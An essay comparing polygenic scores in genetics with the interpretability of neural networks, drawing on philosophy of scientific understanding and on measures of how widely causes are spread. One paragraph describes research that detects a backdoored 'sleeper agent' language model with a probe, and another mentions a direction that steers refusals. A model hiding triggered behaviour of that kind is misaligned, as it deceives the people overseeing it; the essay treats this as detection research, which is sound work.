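# What Counts as Understanding When a Model's Competence Has Massively Distributed Causes

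## Polygenic scores, neural networks and the question they share

Many human traits that vary by degree, such as height, blood pressure and the risk of schizophrenia, depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a very small effect. Geneticists call such traits polygenic. They can read a person's DNA, add up the small effects and predict the trait better than chance, but nobody knows what most of the variants do in the body. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are in a similar position. A network's answer depends on a vast number of internal quantities that no programmer chose. Researchers can sometimes predict the network's behaviour from those quantities, and can change its behaviour by changing them, even when they cannot describe the steps that lead from a question to an answer.

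Geneticists and philosophers have argued for years over whether this kind of prediction counts as understanding. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, face a practical version of the question because they have to decide what to aim for and how to tell whether they have achieved it.

### From DNA letters to a score

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, and any two people share nearly all of it. A single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a position where people commonly differ by one letter. People inherit one copy of most chromosomes from each parent, so at a SNP where the letter can be A or G, each person usually has zero, one or two copies of the G.

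A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, measures up to millions of SNPs in a large sample of people. For each SNP, it tests whether people with more copies of one variant, such as a G, tend to be taller or to have a disease more often. Each test yields an effect size and a p-value, the probability of an association at least that strong if the SNP had no relation to the trait. A million tests produce many associations by chance, so geneticists usually accept an association only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

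The effects that pass this test are small. *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) puts the median effect on height at 1.43 millimetres. *Whole-exome sequencing analysis identifies risk genes for schizophrenia* gives an average odds ratio of 1.06 for schizophrenia, which means that the risk letter is associated with about 6% higher odds of illness.

A SNP can be associated with a trait without affecting it. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to pass from parent to child together, so variants that lie close to each other occur in the same people more often than chance would predict. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium, and it typically extends across 10,000 to 100,000 letters of DNA. If a G with no effect on height sits near a variant that does affect it, the G will correlate with height and help to predict it, even though swapping the G for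 an A would not change anyone's height. Most associated SNPs are like this G. Woodward and Kendler (2023), in *Polygene Risk Scores*, cite two large studies, one of depression and one of schizophrenia, in which researchers could identify fewer than 10% of the associated SNPs as likely causes.

A polygenic score adds the SNPs up:

S = Σ bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of the counted letter that a person carries at SNP i, and bᵢ is the weight that the GWAS estimated for that letter. *Methodologies underpinning polygenic risk scores estimation* (Ndong Sima, Step and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the weights come from one sample of people (the discovery sample) and the counts from another (the target sample). Researchers use separate samples because a score tested on the people who supplied its weights would partly fit chance patterns in that sample.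 In the traditional method, they also thin out SNPs in strong linkage disequilibrium to avoid counting one signal several times.

Take two invented people, Ana and Ben, and four invented SNPs that affect height.

| SNP | Weight b (mm per copy) | Ana's copies | Ana's b × x | Ben's copies | Ben's b × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |
| 3 | +0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
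| 4 | +1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **4.5** | | **−1.2** |

The score predicts that Ana will be 5.7 millimetres taller than Ben, other things being equal. A third person with 1, 0, 2 and 2 copies would also score 4.5, despite having a different genotype and quite possibly different biology. The sum does not preserve these differences. Real scores have the same form but use thousands of SNPs or more, and for a disease the weights are usually logarithms of odds ratios.

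Geneticists judge a polygenic score by the share of a trait's variance it explains. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the share, written R², runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). People either have a disease or don't, so geneticists often assume that each person has a continuous underlying "liability" and becomes ill if it passes some threshold. They then report the share of variance in liability that the score explains.

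Heritability limits how well any such score can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the proportion of a trait's variation in a population that is due to genes. It describes a population, so a heritability of 0.8 for height does not mean that genes produced 80% of any one person's height. Researchers can estimate it without identifying any causal variants, by checking whether people who are more alike genetically are also more alike in the trait. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, did this with the whole genomes of 347,630 people. They estimated the heritability of height at 0.71, whereas comparing relatives gave 0.88. Across 34 traits and diseases, the sequenced variants accounted on average for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Yet the same paper describes the nature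 and effect size of most causal variants as still largely unknown. Researchers can therefore account for nearly all of a trait's heritability without having identified most of the variants that cause it.

### How genetics arrived at the score

In the early 1900s two schools disagreed about heredity. The Mendelians studied traits that come in distinct types, such as smooth and wrinkled peas, and wanted to know how genes work. The biometricians, followers of Francis Galton, measured traits that vary continuously, such as height, and doubted that Mendel's laws applied to them. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (Plomin, 2023) recounts that the biometricians thought those laws were peculiar to pea plants.

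Ronald Fisher reconciled the two in 1918 by showing that if many genes affect a trait, Mendel's random shuffling of variants produces a smooth bell curve. Suppose a gene has two variants, and each copy of one of them adds a fixed amount to the trait. A person carries two copies of the gene, so there are three possible totals. Ten genes with the same effect give 21 totals, and a hundred give 201. With a hundred, the steps are too fine to notice and most people land near the middle. Fisher's argument was about the form of inheritance and did not identify any genes. Boyle and colleagues note that through the rest of the century, nobody knew how many would matter for a typical trait.

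Most human geneticists expected a handful of genes to underlie each common condition. Their main tool in the 1980s and 1990s was linkage analysis, which follows a disease through families and looks for stretches of chromosome that are inherited along with it. It worked well for disorders that depend on a single gene, including cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease, but failed on common conditions such as hypertension and schizophrenia because it cannot detect small effects. When a 1999 study of autism found almost no such stretches, the researchers inferred that perhaps 15 or more genetic locations were involved, a guess that seemed high at the time.

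Researchers then turned to candidate genes. They picked genes with a plausible biological link to the trait, typically ones that act on the brain's chemical messengers, and tested whether variants in them correlated with it. Thousands of papers reported associations that did not hold up. Plomin gives the example of 12 candidate genes for intelligence, none of which replicated when researchers retested them in three large samples. Weak statistics were largely to blame, but the episode is slightly awkward for anyone who thinks mechanism should come first, because these researchers had started from a guess about mechanism. Researchers succeeded when they tested the whole genome without such a guess, once cheap chips in the 2000s could read hundreds of thousands of SNPs per person.

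Purcell, Wray and colleagues (2009) produced the first major polygenic score for a human disease in *Common polygenic variation contributes to risk of schizophrenia*. Their GWAS compared 3,322 people with schizophrenia and 3,587 without, and found almost no SNPs that passed the usual threshold on their own. So they loosened the threshold, and from a list of 74,062 roughly independent SNPs they kept every one with a p-value below 0.5. That was about half the list, and it must have included a great many SNPs with no bearing on the disease. They combined these SNPs into a weighted score and applied it to a separate sample of 2,687 patients and 2,656 controls. The patients scored higher on average, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

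That number looks overwhelming, and the score explained about 3% of the variance. The two figures answer different questions. A p-value measures how hard it would be to get the result by luck, and it shrinks as the sample grows, so with thousands of people even a feeble relation becomes practically certain. Variance explained measures how strong the relation is. Purcell and colleagues wrote that their scores had "little value for individual risk prediction". (Philosophers and geneticists usually quote the 3% as variance in liability. Strictly it is 3.2% on a related measure for yes-or-no outcomes, Nagelkerke's pseudo-R², so it does not compare exactly with later figures for liability.)

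Purcell and colleagues' more lasting result was that schizophrenia has very many genetic causes, though they admitted that they could not tell which SNPs in their score were true risk variants. Prediction improved as they included weaker and weaker SNPs. In their simulations of a disease with only 100 common causal variants, prediction got worse instead, because the strong SNPs came in early and every later addition diluted the score. The real data fitted a large number of common variants with tiny effects.

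### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the input is text, cut into words or fragments called tokens, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. A network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.1, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the neuron's output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 6, the total is −0.1 and the output is zero. The neuron's output is called its activation, and researchers use the same word for the list of numbers that a larger part of the network produces.

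The sum inside a neuron has the same form as a polygenic score, but the neuron then applies a function that makes the effect of one input depend on the others. For example, a small increase in the first input can raise the output when the second input is 3 but have no effect when it is 6. Networks stack neurons in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs, so these dependencies accumulate.

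Training sets the weights, which start out random. A training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. People design this procedure and choose the data. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

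Most language models are transformers, which have a particular layout. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream. In every layer, components called attention heads move information from one token's position to another, a block of neurons then transforms the information at each position, and both add their results to the stream. What the stream holds at the end is

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + …

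where h₀ is the list for the original token, and a and m are what the attention heads and the neurons of each layer added. This too looks like a polygenic score, and the resemblance is useful up to a point, since it lets researchers ask how much each component contributed. But each term depends on what the earlier layers wrote. Remove a₁ and every later term may change.

### What researchers can observe and change

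Someone with full access to a neural network can read every weight and activation, run the same input repeatedly, and change any value partway through to see what happens. Human geneticists cannot edit one letter of a person's DNA and rerun that person's life. Access is therefore much less of an obstacle in networks than in people. The difficulty in networks is working out what the weights and activations represent, because they are not labeled.

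To attach labels, researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in their activations, which is a pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if changing it changes the corresponding behaviour. Single neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things. One possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them.

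A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, like a polygenic score, but with activations in place of letter counts. It also has the same main weakness. A SNP can predict height because it lies near a cause of height, and a probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property, or by reading information that the rest of the network never uses.

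Interventions address this weakness. In ablation, researchers remove or zero a part of the network and see what changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations to push the behaviour one way. Researchers call a set of connected parts a circuit when they think it carries out an identifiable computation. A claim about a circuit covers the most of all these, because it includes both the parts and how they work together.

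### Three candidate goals

Predictive validity is success at predicting cases that played no part in building the predictor. *Mapping genomic loci implicates genes and synaptic biology in schizophrenia* (2022) reports a schizophrenia score built from 67,390 patients in the core sample alone, about twenty times as many as in 2009. The score explained 7.3% of the variance in liability. Given one random patient and one random control of European ancestry, it ranks the patient higher about 72% of the time, which makes it useful in research but too weak for diagnosis.

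Barez and colleagues describe an example from AI that did far better on the same ranking test. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a sign that the year is 2024. They recorded the model's activations on a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe scored above 99% at spotting triggered inputs. The researchers suspected that many other directions would have worked as well, since the trigger changes the activations so much. If so, the high score is weak evidence of what the chosen direction represents.

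Causal knowledge goes beyond a forecast but doesn't require knowing the mechanism. People knew that aspirin relieves headaches long before anyone knew how. Woodward and Kendler use this example to separate causation from mechanism, by which they mean the intermediate factors or pathways between a cause and its effect. A causal summary states what changes when something is altered and leaves those steps out. For genetic variants, they argue that the quantity to look for is the average causal effect, which is the mean change in the outcome across a population if one intervened to change the variant. The effect is averaged because the same variant may act differently in different people.

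In the 2022 schizophrenia study, a comparison with correlated neighbouring variants gave one SNP in the gene *SLC39A8* a probability above 99% of being a cause of the association. If it is a cause, changing that letter of DNA would slightly shift the average risk of schizophrenia, by whatever biological route. The evidence is statistical, though, because nobody has tested this by altering the SNP in people. Interventions are easy in neural networks. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. This shows that the direction has an effect, but not how the model arrives at a refusal in ordinary use, and other directions may matter too.

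A partial mechanistic account explains only some of a mechanism's parts and steps. For schizophrenia, the best-known example involves the gene *C4A*. Structural differences in the DNA around it change how active the gene is, and its activity correlates with risk. According to *Molecular Signatures of Schizophrenia and Insights into Potential Biological Convergence*, the link may run through synaptic pruning, the trimming of connections between brain cells, during adolescence. This account covers one of the 287 locations that the 2022 study reported.

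The standard example in networks is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. After A B C A B, for example, it predicts C. It needs two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. At the second B, an induction head finds the position with that information and raises the probability of the token there, C. In a small transformer with two layers and no neuron blocks, this circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. In larger models the same principle holds, but the surrounding circuitry is more complicated.

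## What a claim to understand something should let you do

People claim to understand something when they can forecast it, intervene on it successfully, or trace part of its mechanism. Philosophers of science have proposed different accounts of understanding, and a polygenic score or a probe can satisfy one account while failing another.

### Four accounts of understanding

James Woodward, co-author of the paper on polygene risk scores, ties explanation to what philosophers call w-questions, which ask "what would have happened if things had been different?" Someone who can explain why a pan of water boiled can say what would have happened with the gas turned down, or on top of a mountain. The more of these questions a person can answer correctly, the better the explanation.

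W-questions are about interventions, which change one thing and leave the rest alone, so they are harder than forecasts. A SNP that merely lies near a cause of height can help forecast Ana's height, but using it to predict how tall she would be with a different letter there would give the wrong answer.

Henk de Regt's account puts more weight on the person who understands. In *Scientific understanding*, he treats understanding as the skill of using a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to the people using it. A review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For instance, anyone who pictures a gas as moving particles can see that heating a sealed container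 will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often.

A polygenic score does poorly by this standard. We can easily see that another copy of a letter with a positive weight raises the score, but with thousands of SNPs, nobody can tell which of two people will score higher without doing the sum. A neural network does worse, because even the direction of an input's effect can depend on the other inputs.

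De Regt does not require the theory to be true, so his account allows useful fictions but also bad ones. His reviewer objects that a just-so story, invented to fit the known facts, might meet his standard. Khalifa, in *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?*, argues more broadly that older ideas about explanation could replace de Regt's account without loss. Just-so stories are a practical worry in interpretability, where a tidy description of what a neuron detects can be easy to reason with but wrong.

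A third group of philosophers, the mechanists, hold that explaining something means identifying its parts, what each part does and how they are organised. The induction circuit has all three: two attention heads, their copying and matching, and an arrangement in which one head reads what the other wrote. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how biologists reach such explanations by breaking an ability down into simpler functions, locating each function in some part of the system, and sometimes rebuilding the system from the parts to check that it works.

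In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan asks whether scientists need to understand a model to understand the world with it. Sullivan starts with a simple case, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were its own type, until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated. Scientists can learn from this without following each coin's path, or even knowing whether the model ran on a board or a computer. But the model showed only how segregation could arise. Evidence that a preference for similar neighbours influences where real people live came years later, and it was limited. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty", and argues that it is the main obstacle to understanding.

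She supports the argument by comparing three deep neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies moles as healthy or cancerous from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so link uncertainty is low.
- Another, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of disorders from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its makers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
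- A third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its makers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, although it relied partly on grooming and on the conventions of profile pictures. Here link uncertainty is vast.

Understanding differs between the cases even though the opacity is the same, so Sullivan concludes that opacity is not the main obstacle. Dermatologists already had most of the understanding in the melanoma case, which raises the question of how much of it comes from the network. Sullivan answers that the network can also reveal new visual patterns for them to investigate.

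Polygenic scores fit Sullivan's view rather well. A weighted sum is not opaque, yet a score explains little because researchers don't know which of its SNPs are causes. Interpretability is different because the network itself is the thing to explain, and Sullivan grants that a black box can prevent people from understanding how a model works. Link uncertainty still arises, but between the network and the researcher's description of it. A label on a feature or a diagram of a circuit is also a model, and researchers have to show that it matches the network.

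### Why individuals differ, and how one system works

A geneticist who studies height may want to know why some people are taller than others, or how a human body grows at all. These questions can have very different answers. Nobody grows without a heart, but everyone has one, so having a heart explains none of the variation in height.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that his colleagues were confusing the two questions. In his paper, reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), he imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask what share of the wall each built. Genes and environment work together like the mortar mixer and the bricklayer, so nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

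Geneticists get around this by dividing up differences from the average instead. In Lewontin's notation,

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one individual's measurement and μ is the population mean. G is the mean for everyone with the same genotype, E is the mean for everyone in the same environment, GE is what the particular combination of genotype and environment adds, and e is noise. Squaring and averaging each term gives its share of the variance.

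Suppose a plant comes in two types. Type A grows to 30 centimetres in cool plots and 20 in warm ones, and type B does the reverse. There is no noise, and each type is spread evenly across the plots. The shares then depend on how many plants and plots of each kind there are:

| Plots | Plants | Share due to genotype | Share due to environment | Share due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cool, half warm | Half A, half B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
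| 90% cool | Half A, half B | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| All cool | Half A, half B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half cool, half warm | 90% A | 0% | 64% | 36% |

In the field with 90% cool plots, type A averages 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 centimetres and type B averages 21. Each type's mean is 4 centimetres from the overall mean of 25, so the genetic variance is 4² = 16. Every plant is 5 centimetres from the overall mean, so the total variance is 5² = 25. The genetic share of the variance is therefore 16/25, or 64%.

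The plants work in the same way in every row. Only the mix changes, and that moves the genetic share of the variance from 0% to 100%. This is what Lewontin means by calling the analysis of variance "local". It describes one population in one set of conditions and is a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed those conditions. A farmer who learned from the all-cool field that height is 100% genetic might conclude that temperature doesn't matter, even though it changes height by 10 centimetres.

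The one exception is when the effects are additive, as they would be if type A were 5 centimetres taller than type B at every temperature. A comparison made in one field would then hold in the others. Lewontin thought geneticists assumed additivity far too readily. He cited an experiment that measured how well fruit fly larvae of many genotypes survived at three temperatures. The genotypes responded quite differently, and one that did better than another at one temperature often did worse at the next.

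Lewontin went on to urge geneticists to stop estimating these shares altogether, which is harsher than his argument requires. It is reasonable to ask why individuals differ, and a share of variance answers that question for the population in which it was measured. Examples like the one above also make the next step, identifying the relevant factor, look too easy. Taylor (2006) makes this complaint about Lewontin's own examples in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*. In the table, temperature is the relevant factor by stipulation. A real researcher may see only that varieties differ from place to place, and must still find out what about the places matters.

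Lewontin instead wanted the "norm of reaction", a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Nobody can compile one for human height, but researchers can come much closer with a neural network. They lose this advantage if they report only an average over test prompts. A component that strongly affects refusals on harmful requests might do nothing on ordinary ones, so its average effect depends on the mix of prompts, much as the genetic share depends on the mix of plots.

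### Simplifications that suit one purpose and not another

A polygenic score is additive, meaning that each copy of a DNA letter adds the same amount for everyone, whatever their other genes and surroundings. Serpico (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, calls this an idealisation, a deliberate misrepresentation that serves some purpose, and asks whether it still serves the purposes for which people now use scores. He borrows a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, under which a simplification is safe if removing it would make no difference to how well the model serves its purpose.

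In 1918 Fisher wanted to reconcile Mendel's laws with smooth variation, and treating the effects as additive did no harm for that purpose. For prediction, it may not be enough. Serpico cites studies of obesity in which a score explained different amounts of variance in groups that differed in smoking, exercise or sugar consumption, so a score that allowed for such interactions might predict better. His argument about treatment is stronger. Even with a nearly perfect forecast of obesity, a doctor would not know what to change without knowing which environments bring out a person's genetic risk, and the additive formula leaves that information out.

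Serpico discusses two other idealisations. One is that genetic risk follows a bell curve. For diseases that people either have or don't have, this began as a choice of scale. Douglas Falconer, who introduced the idea of liability in 1965, defined it to have that shape. Serpico thinks the assumption probably makes no difference to prediction, but it can mislead anyone who treats a person's place on the curve as a biological fact.

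The other is that single letters are the right units of genetic causation. Hundreds of different mutations can cause phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disease, but in all patients the same protein doesn't work properly. Serpico argues that if SNPs are the wrong units, it is unclear why scores based on them should predict anything. This seems too strong, because a SNP can predict a trait without causing it. His objection is much stronger against someone who wants to explain or treat the trait.

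Interpretability researchers make similar assumptions. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that anyone who uses one assumes, before seeing any results, that few features are active at once and that they combine by addition. That theory may be good enough for detecting a topic in a model's activations and still be wrong about how the model computes.

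### Understanding the recipe or the result

Perhaps we should look for an explanation in how a network is designed and trained, rather than in the trained network itself. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define an image-recognition network and its training. People can understand this code, teach it and adapt it to new problems. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose understanding such a network through its objective (what training rewards), its learning rule (how training changes the weights) and its architecture (how the parts connect).

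Lillicrap and Kording's argument rests on compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. People have tried for centuries to distil the game into books, but any short list leaves out rules that still matter a good deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any network that deals with the world at large, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. A network has to store such facts, and no short description will contain them all.

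This is close to the polygenic picture, in which many causes each contribute a little and no short list of them covers most of the total. The proposed solution also has a precedent in genetics, since Fisher explained the form of inheritance without identifying a single gene. In Woodward's terms, though, the recipe answers only some questions. It helps predict what would happen if engineers changed the training data or the objective, but it is little help in explaining why a finished model refused one request and accepted another, or in finding which part to change to stop that behavior.

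Kästner and Crook want answers to questions of the latter kind, and say explicitly that they are interested in the structure a network learns rather than the architecture its programmers specified. They give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Nobody would have predicted this from ordinary reliability tests, or in any obvious way from the training recipe. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and similar mistakes easy to foresee.

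Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect. Some appeared to detect curves, so the researchers traced their connections back to the input. They found that early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and even later ones combine those into full curves. They also tested the curve neurons on artificial images that varied in fill and colour. Finally, one of them used this account to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to images much as the original did.

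About 50,000 weights could therefore be summarised in a few sentences, which is the sort of compression that Lillicrap and Kording doubted. But detecting curves is a small part of recognising a dog, and curves may be unusually simple. Kästner and Crook want an account of how whole systems work, and their example falls far short of that. They reply that nobody needs to examine every weight, because the same patterns recur throughout a network and an abstract description is often enough. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand trained networks. The two pairs disagree on the factual question of how much of what a network does lies in recurring patterns and how much in separate facts like those about balloons.

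Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the strictest definition of what a mechanistic explanation of a network would be. It has to be:

- model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself and not the larger product built around it;
- ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process from input to output without gaps;
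- falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the intermediate steps match as well. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, with running totals of 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both arrive at 5,050. An explanation that describes the second method would be behaviourally faithful to the first program but wrong about how it works.

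By this standard, the induction circuit explains one behaviour in a small transformer, but the account of *C4A* in schizophrenia would not yet qualify because its link through synaptic pruning is uncertain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that their programme depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They add that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on many faulty heuristics. A faithful explanation of such a network could be very long.

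### Five tests

These accounts suggest five tests for a claim to understand a trait or a network. A claim can pass some and fail others, and how strictly to apply them depends on what is at stake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who wants to make crude changes to a model can accept a coarser explanation than someone who must guarantee its behaviour. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan likewise argues that higher stakes call for stronger outside evidence and more transparency.

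1. Does it predict new cases? This is predictive validity, and de Regt's account supports it, since he defines understanding as an ability to predict. He means a person reasoning with a theory, however, so a computer that adds up thousands of SNPs can pass without anyone understanding the trait in his sense.

2. Does it predict the results of interventions? This is Woodward's requirement. Researchers should say what they expect before they make the change, and should compare it with a change of similar size somewhere else, in case any disturbance would have had the same effect.

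3. Does it hold in new conditions? Woodward calls this stability, and Lewontin's argument shows why success in one population is not enough. For a genetic claim, new conditions might mean another ancestry or another environment. For a network, they might mean other kinds of prompt, or a later version of the model.

4. Does it name the parts and steps? The mechanists require this, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the steps must match what happens inside the network. Sullivan would not ask it of a model that scientists use to study something else, such as moles.

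5. Does it fit in a human head? De Regt's criterion of intelligibility supports this test, as does Lillicrap and Kording's view that understanding needs a compact description. One way to check is to give people the explanation and ask them roughly what the system will do in an unfamiliar case, without letting them run it. A made-up story can also be short and easy to use, so passing this test means little unless the explanation has passed at least one of the others.

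## How to measure how widely the causes are spread

The claim that something has massively distributed causes is quantitative, and it can be false. Height has thousands of genetic causes, while Huntington's disease has one main one. A long list of causes isn't enough to show that they are massively distributed, because a few of them might account for nearly all of the effect.

### The effective number of causes

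Suppose we can divide an effect among its causes, so that cause i has a share pᵢ and the shares add up to 1. The effective number of causes is

N = 1/Σpᵢ²

If n causes have equal shares, each share is 1/n, the squares add up to 1/n, and N = n. If the shares are unequal, N is less than n, because squaring gives large shares extra weight. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

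N can be misleading on its own. Take a trait with one cause that produces half the effect and 1,000 others that share the rest equally. The squared shares add up to 0.5² + 1,000 × 0.0005² = 0.25025, so N is about 4. A trait with four equal causes also has an N of 4, but its four largest causes produce the whole effect, while the four largest causes of the first trait produce only about half. A report of N should therefore include the share of the effect produced by the largest k causes, for a few values of k.

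| Causes | N | Largest 1 | Largest 10 | Largest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal causes | 4 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| One with half, 1,000 sharing the rest | 4.0 | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 1,000 equal causes | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The largest share, s, also limits N, which must lie between 1/s and 1/s². If no cause has more than 1% of the effect, N is at least 100, however little we know about the rest. If one cause has 10% of the effect, N is at most 100, however many small causes there are. Nobody has fixed a value of N at which "distributed" becomes "massively distributed", so anyone who uses the phrase should give the figures.

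### Height across the genome

Geneticists usually divide a trait's variance among its causes. If a counted letter has frequency f and each copy adds b to the trait, an independent SNP contributes 2f(1−f)b² to the variance. The median effect among SNPs that passed the usual threshold for height is 1.43 millimetres. A SNP with that effect and a frequency of one half contributes about 1 square millimetre. The standard deviation of height among adults of one sex is roughly 65 millimetres, so the variance is 4,225 square millimetres and this SNP accounts for about 0.024% of it. It would take more than 4,000 such SNPs to account for all the variance.

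Boyle and colleagues gathered several kinds of evidence that the causes of height are this small and numerous. One is that each chromosome's contribution to heritability is closely proportional to its length. If a few dozen genes were responsible, some short chromosomes would hold several of them and some long ones would hold hardly any. The pattern also holds on a finer scale, at least for schizophrenia. An earlier study estimated that 71% to 100% of million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to that condition's heritability.

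They then looked at the SNPs that fall short of the threshold. They took the direction of each SNP's effect on height from a very large GWAS and measured the effects again in a smaller, independent sample, averaging over 1,000 SNPs at a time. The averages were positive even for SNPs with p-values as high as 0.5, whereas chance associations would have averaged around zero. The median SNP in the whole genome had an effect of 0.14 millimetres, a tenth of the median among the SNPs that passed the threshold.

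They estimate that 62% of common SNPs are associated with height. Most of these are associated only because they are near a causal variant. Under simplifying assumptions, only about 3.8% of SNPs have an effect of their own, which is still more than 100,000 causal variants. But this count treats a variant that adds a hundredth of a millimetre the same as one that adds two millimetres, so N must be lower.

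The largest study of height so far gives a better idea of how much lower. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent SNPs that passed the threshold. Together these explained about 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry. An earlier study found 697 locations that explained 16%. As a rough calculation, suppose those 697 are the largest of the 12,111. They would then account for 40% of the explained variance, and the other 11,414 SNPs for 60%. If shares were equal within each group, N would be about 3,800. The shares are in fact unequal, so the true figure for these SNPs is lower, but only extreme inequality would bring it near 4.

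Yengo and colleagues also found that their SNPs cluster in 7,209 segments, which cover about 21% of the genome and account for nearly all of the heritability that comes from common SNPs. Boyle and colleagues had inferred that most stretches of 100,000 letters contain a variant that affects height. Both findings could be true if the effects outside the segments are minute, but it is more useful to describe the causes as spread over a fifth of the genome than over all of it.

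### The omnigenic model

Small effects are puzzling partly because most of them don't fall on genes with an obvious connection to the trait, such as genes for bone growth in the case of height. For schizophrenia and two autoimmune diseases, Boyle and colleagues sorted genes by function and found that a category's share of heritability depended mainly on how many SNPs it contained. The largest contributor in each disease was the largest category, protein binding. Where the DNA is active did matter. DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing, but DNA active in most tissues, including the relevant one, contributed about as much per SNP as DNA active only there.

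Their explanation, the omnigenic model, divides the genes active in the relevant cells into two groups. A modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. The rest are peripheral, and affect the trait only by changing what the core genes do. Genes regulate one another through dense networks, in which a few steps connect almost any two genes. A variant that alters the activity of a peripheral gene will therefore slightly disturb some core gene, and so slightly shift the trait.

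Peripheral genes can together account for most of a trait's variance because there are so many of them. If each of 100 core genes contributes 10 units of variance and each of 10,000 peripheral genes contributes 1, the core genes contribute only 9% of the total. N for this trait is about 6,000.

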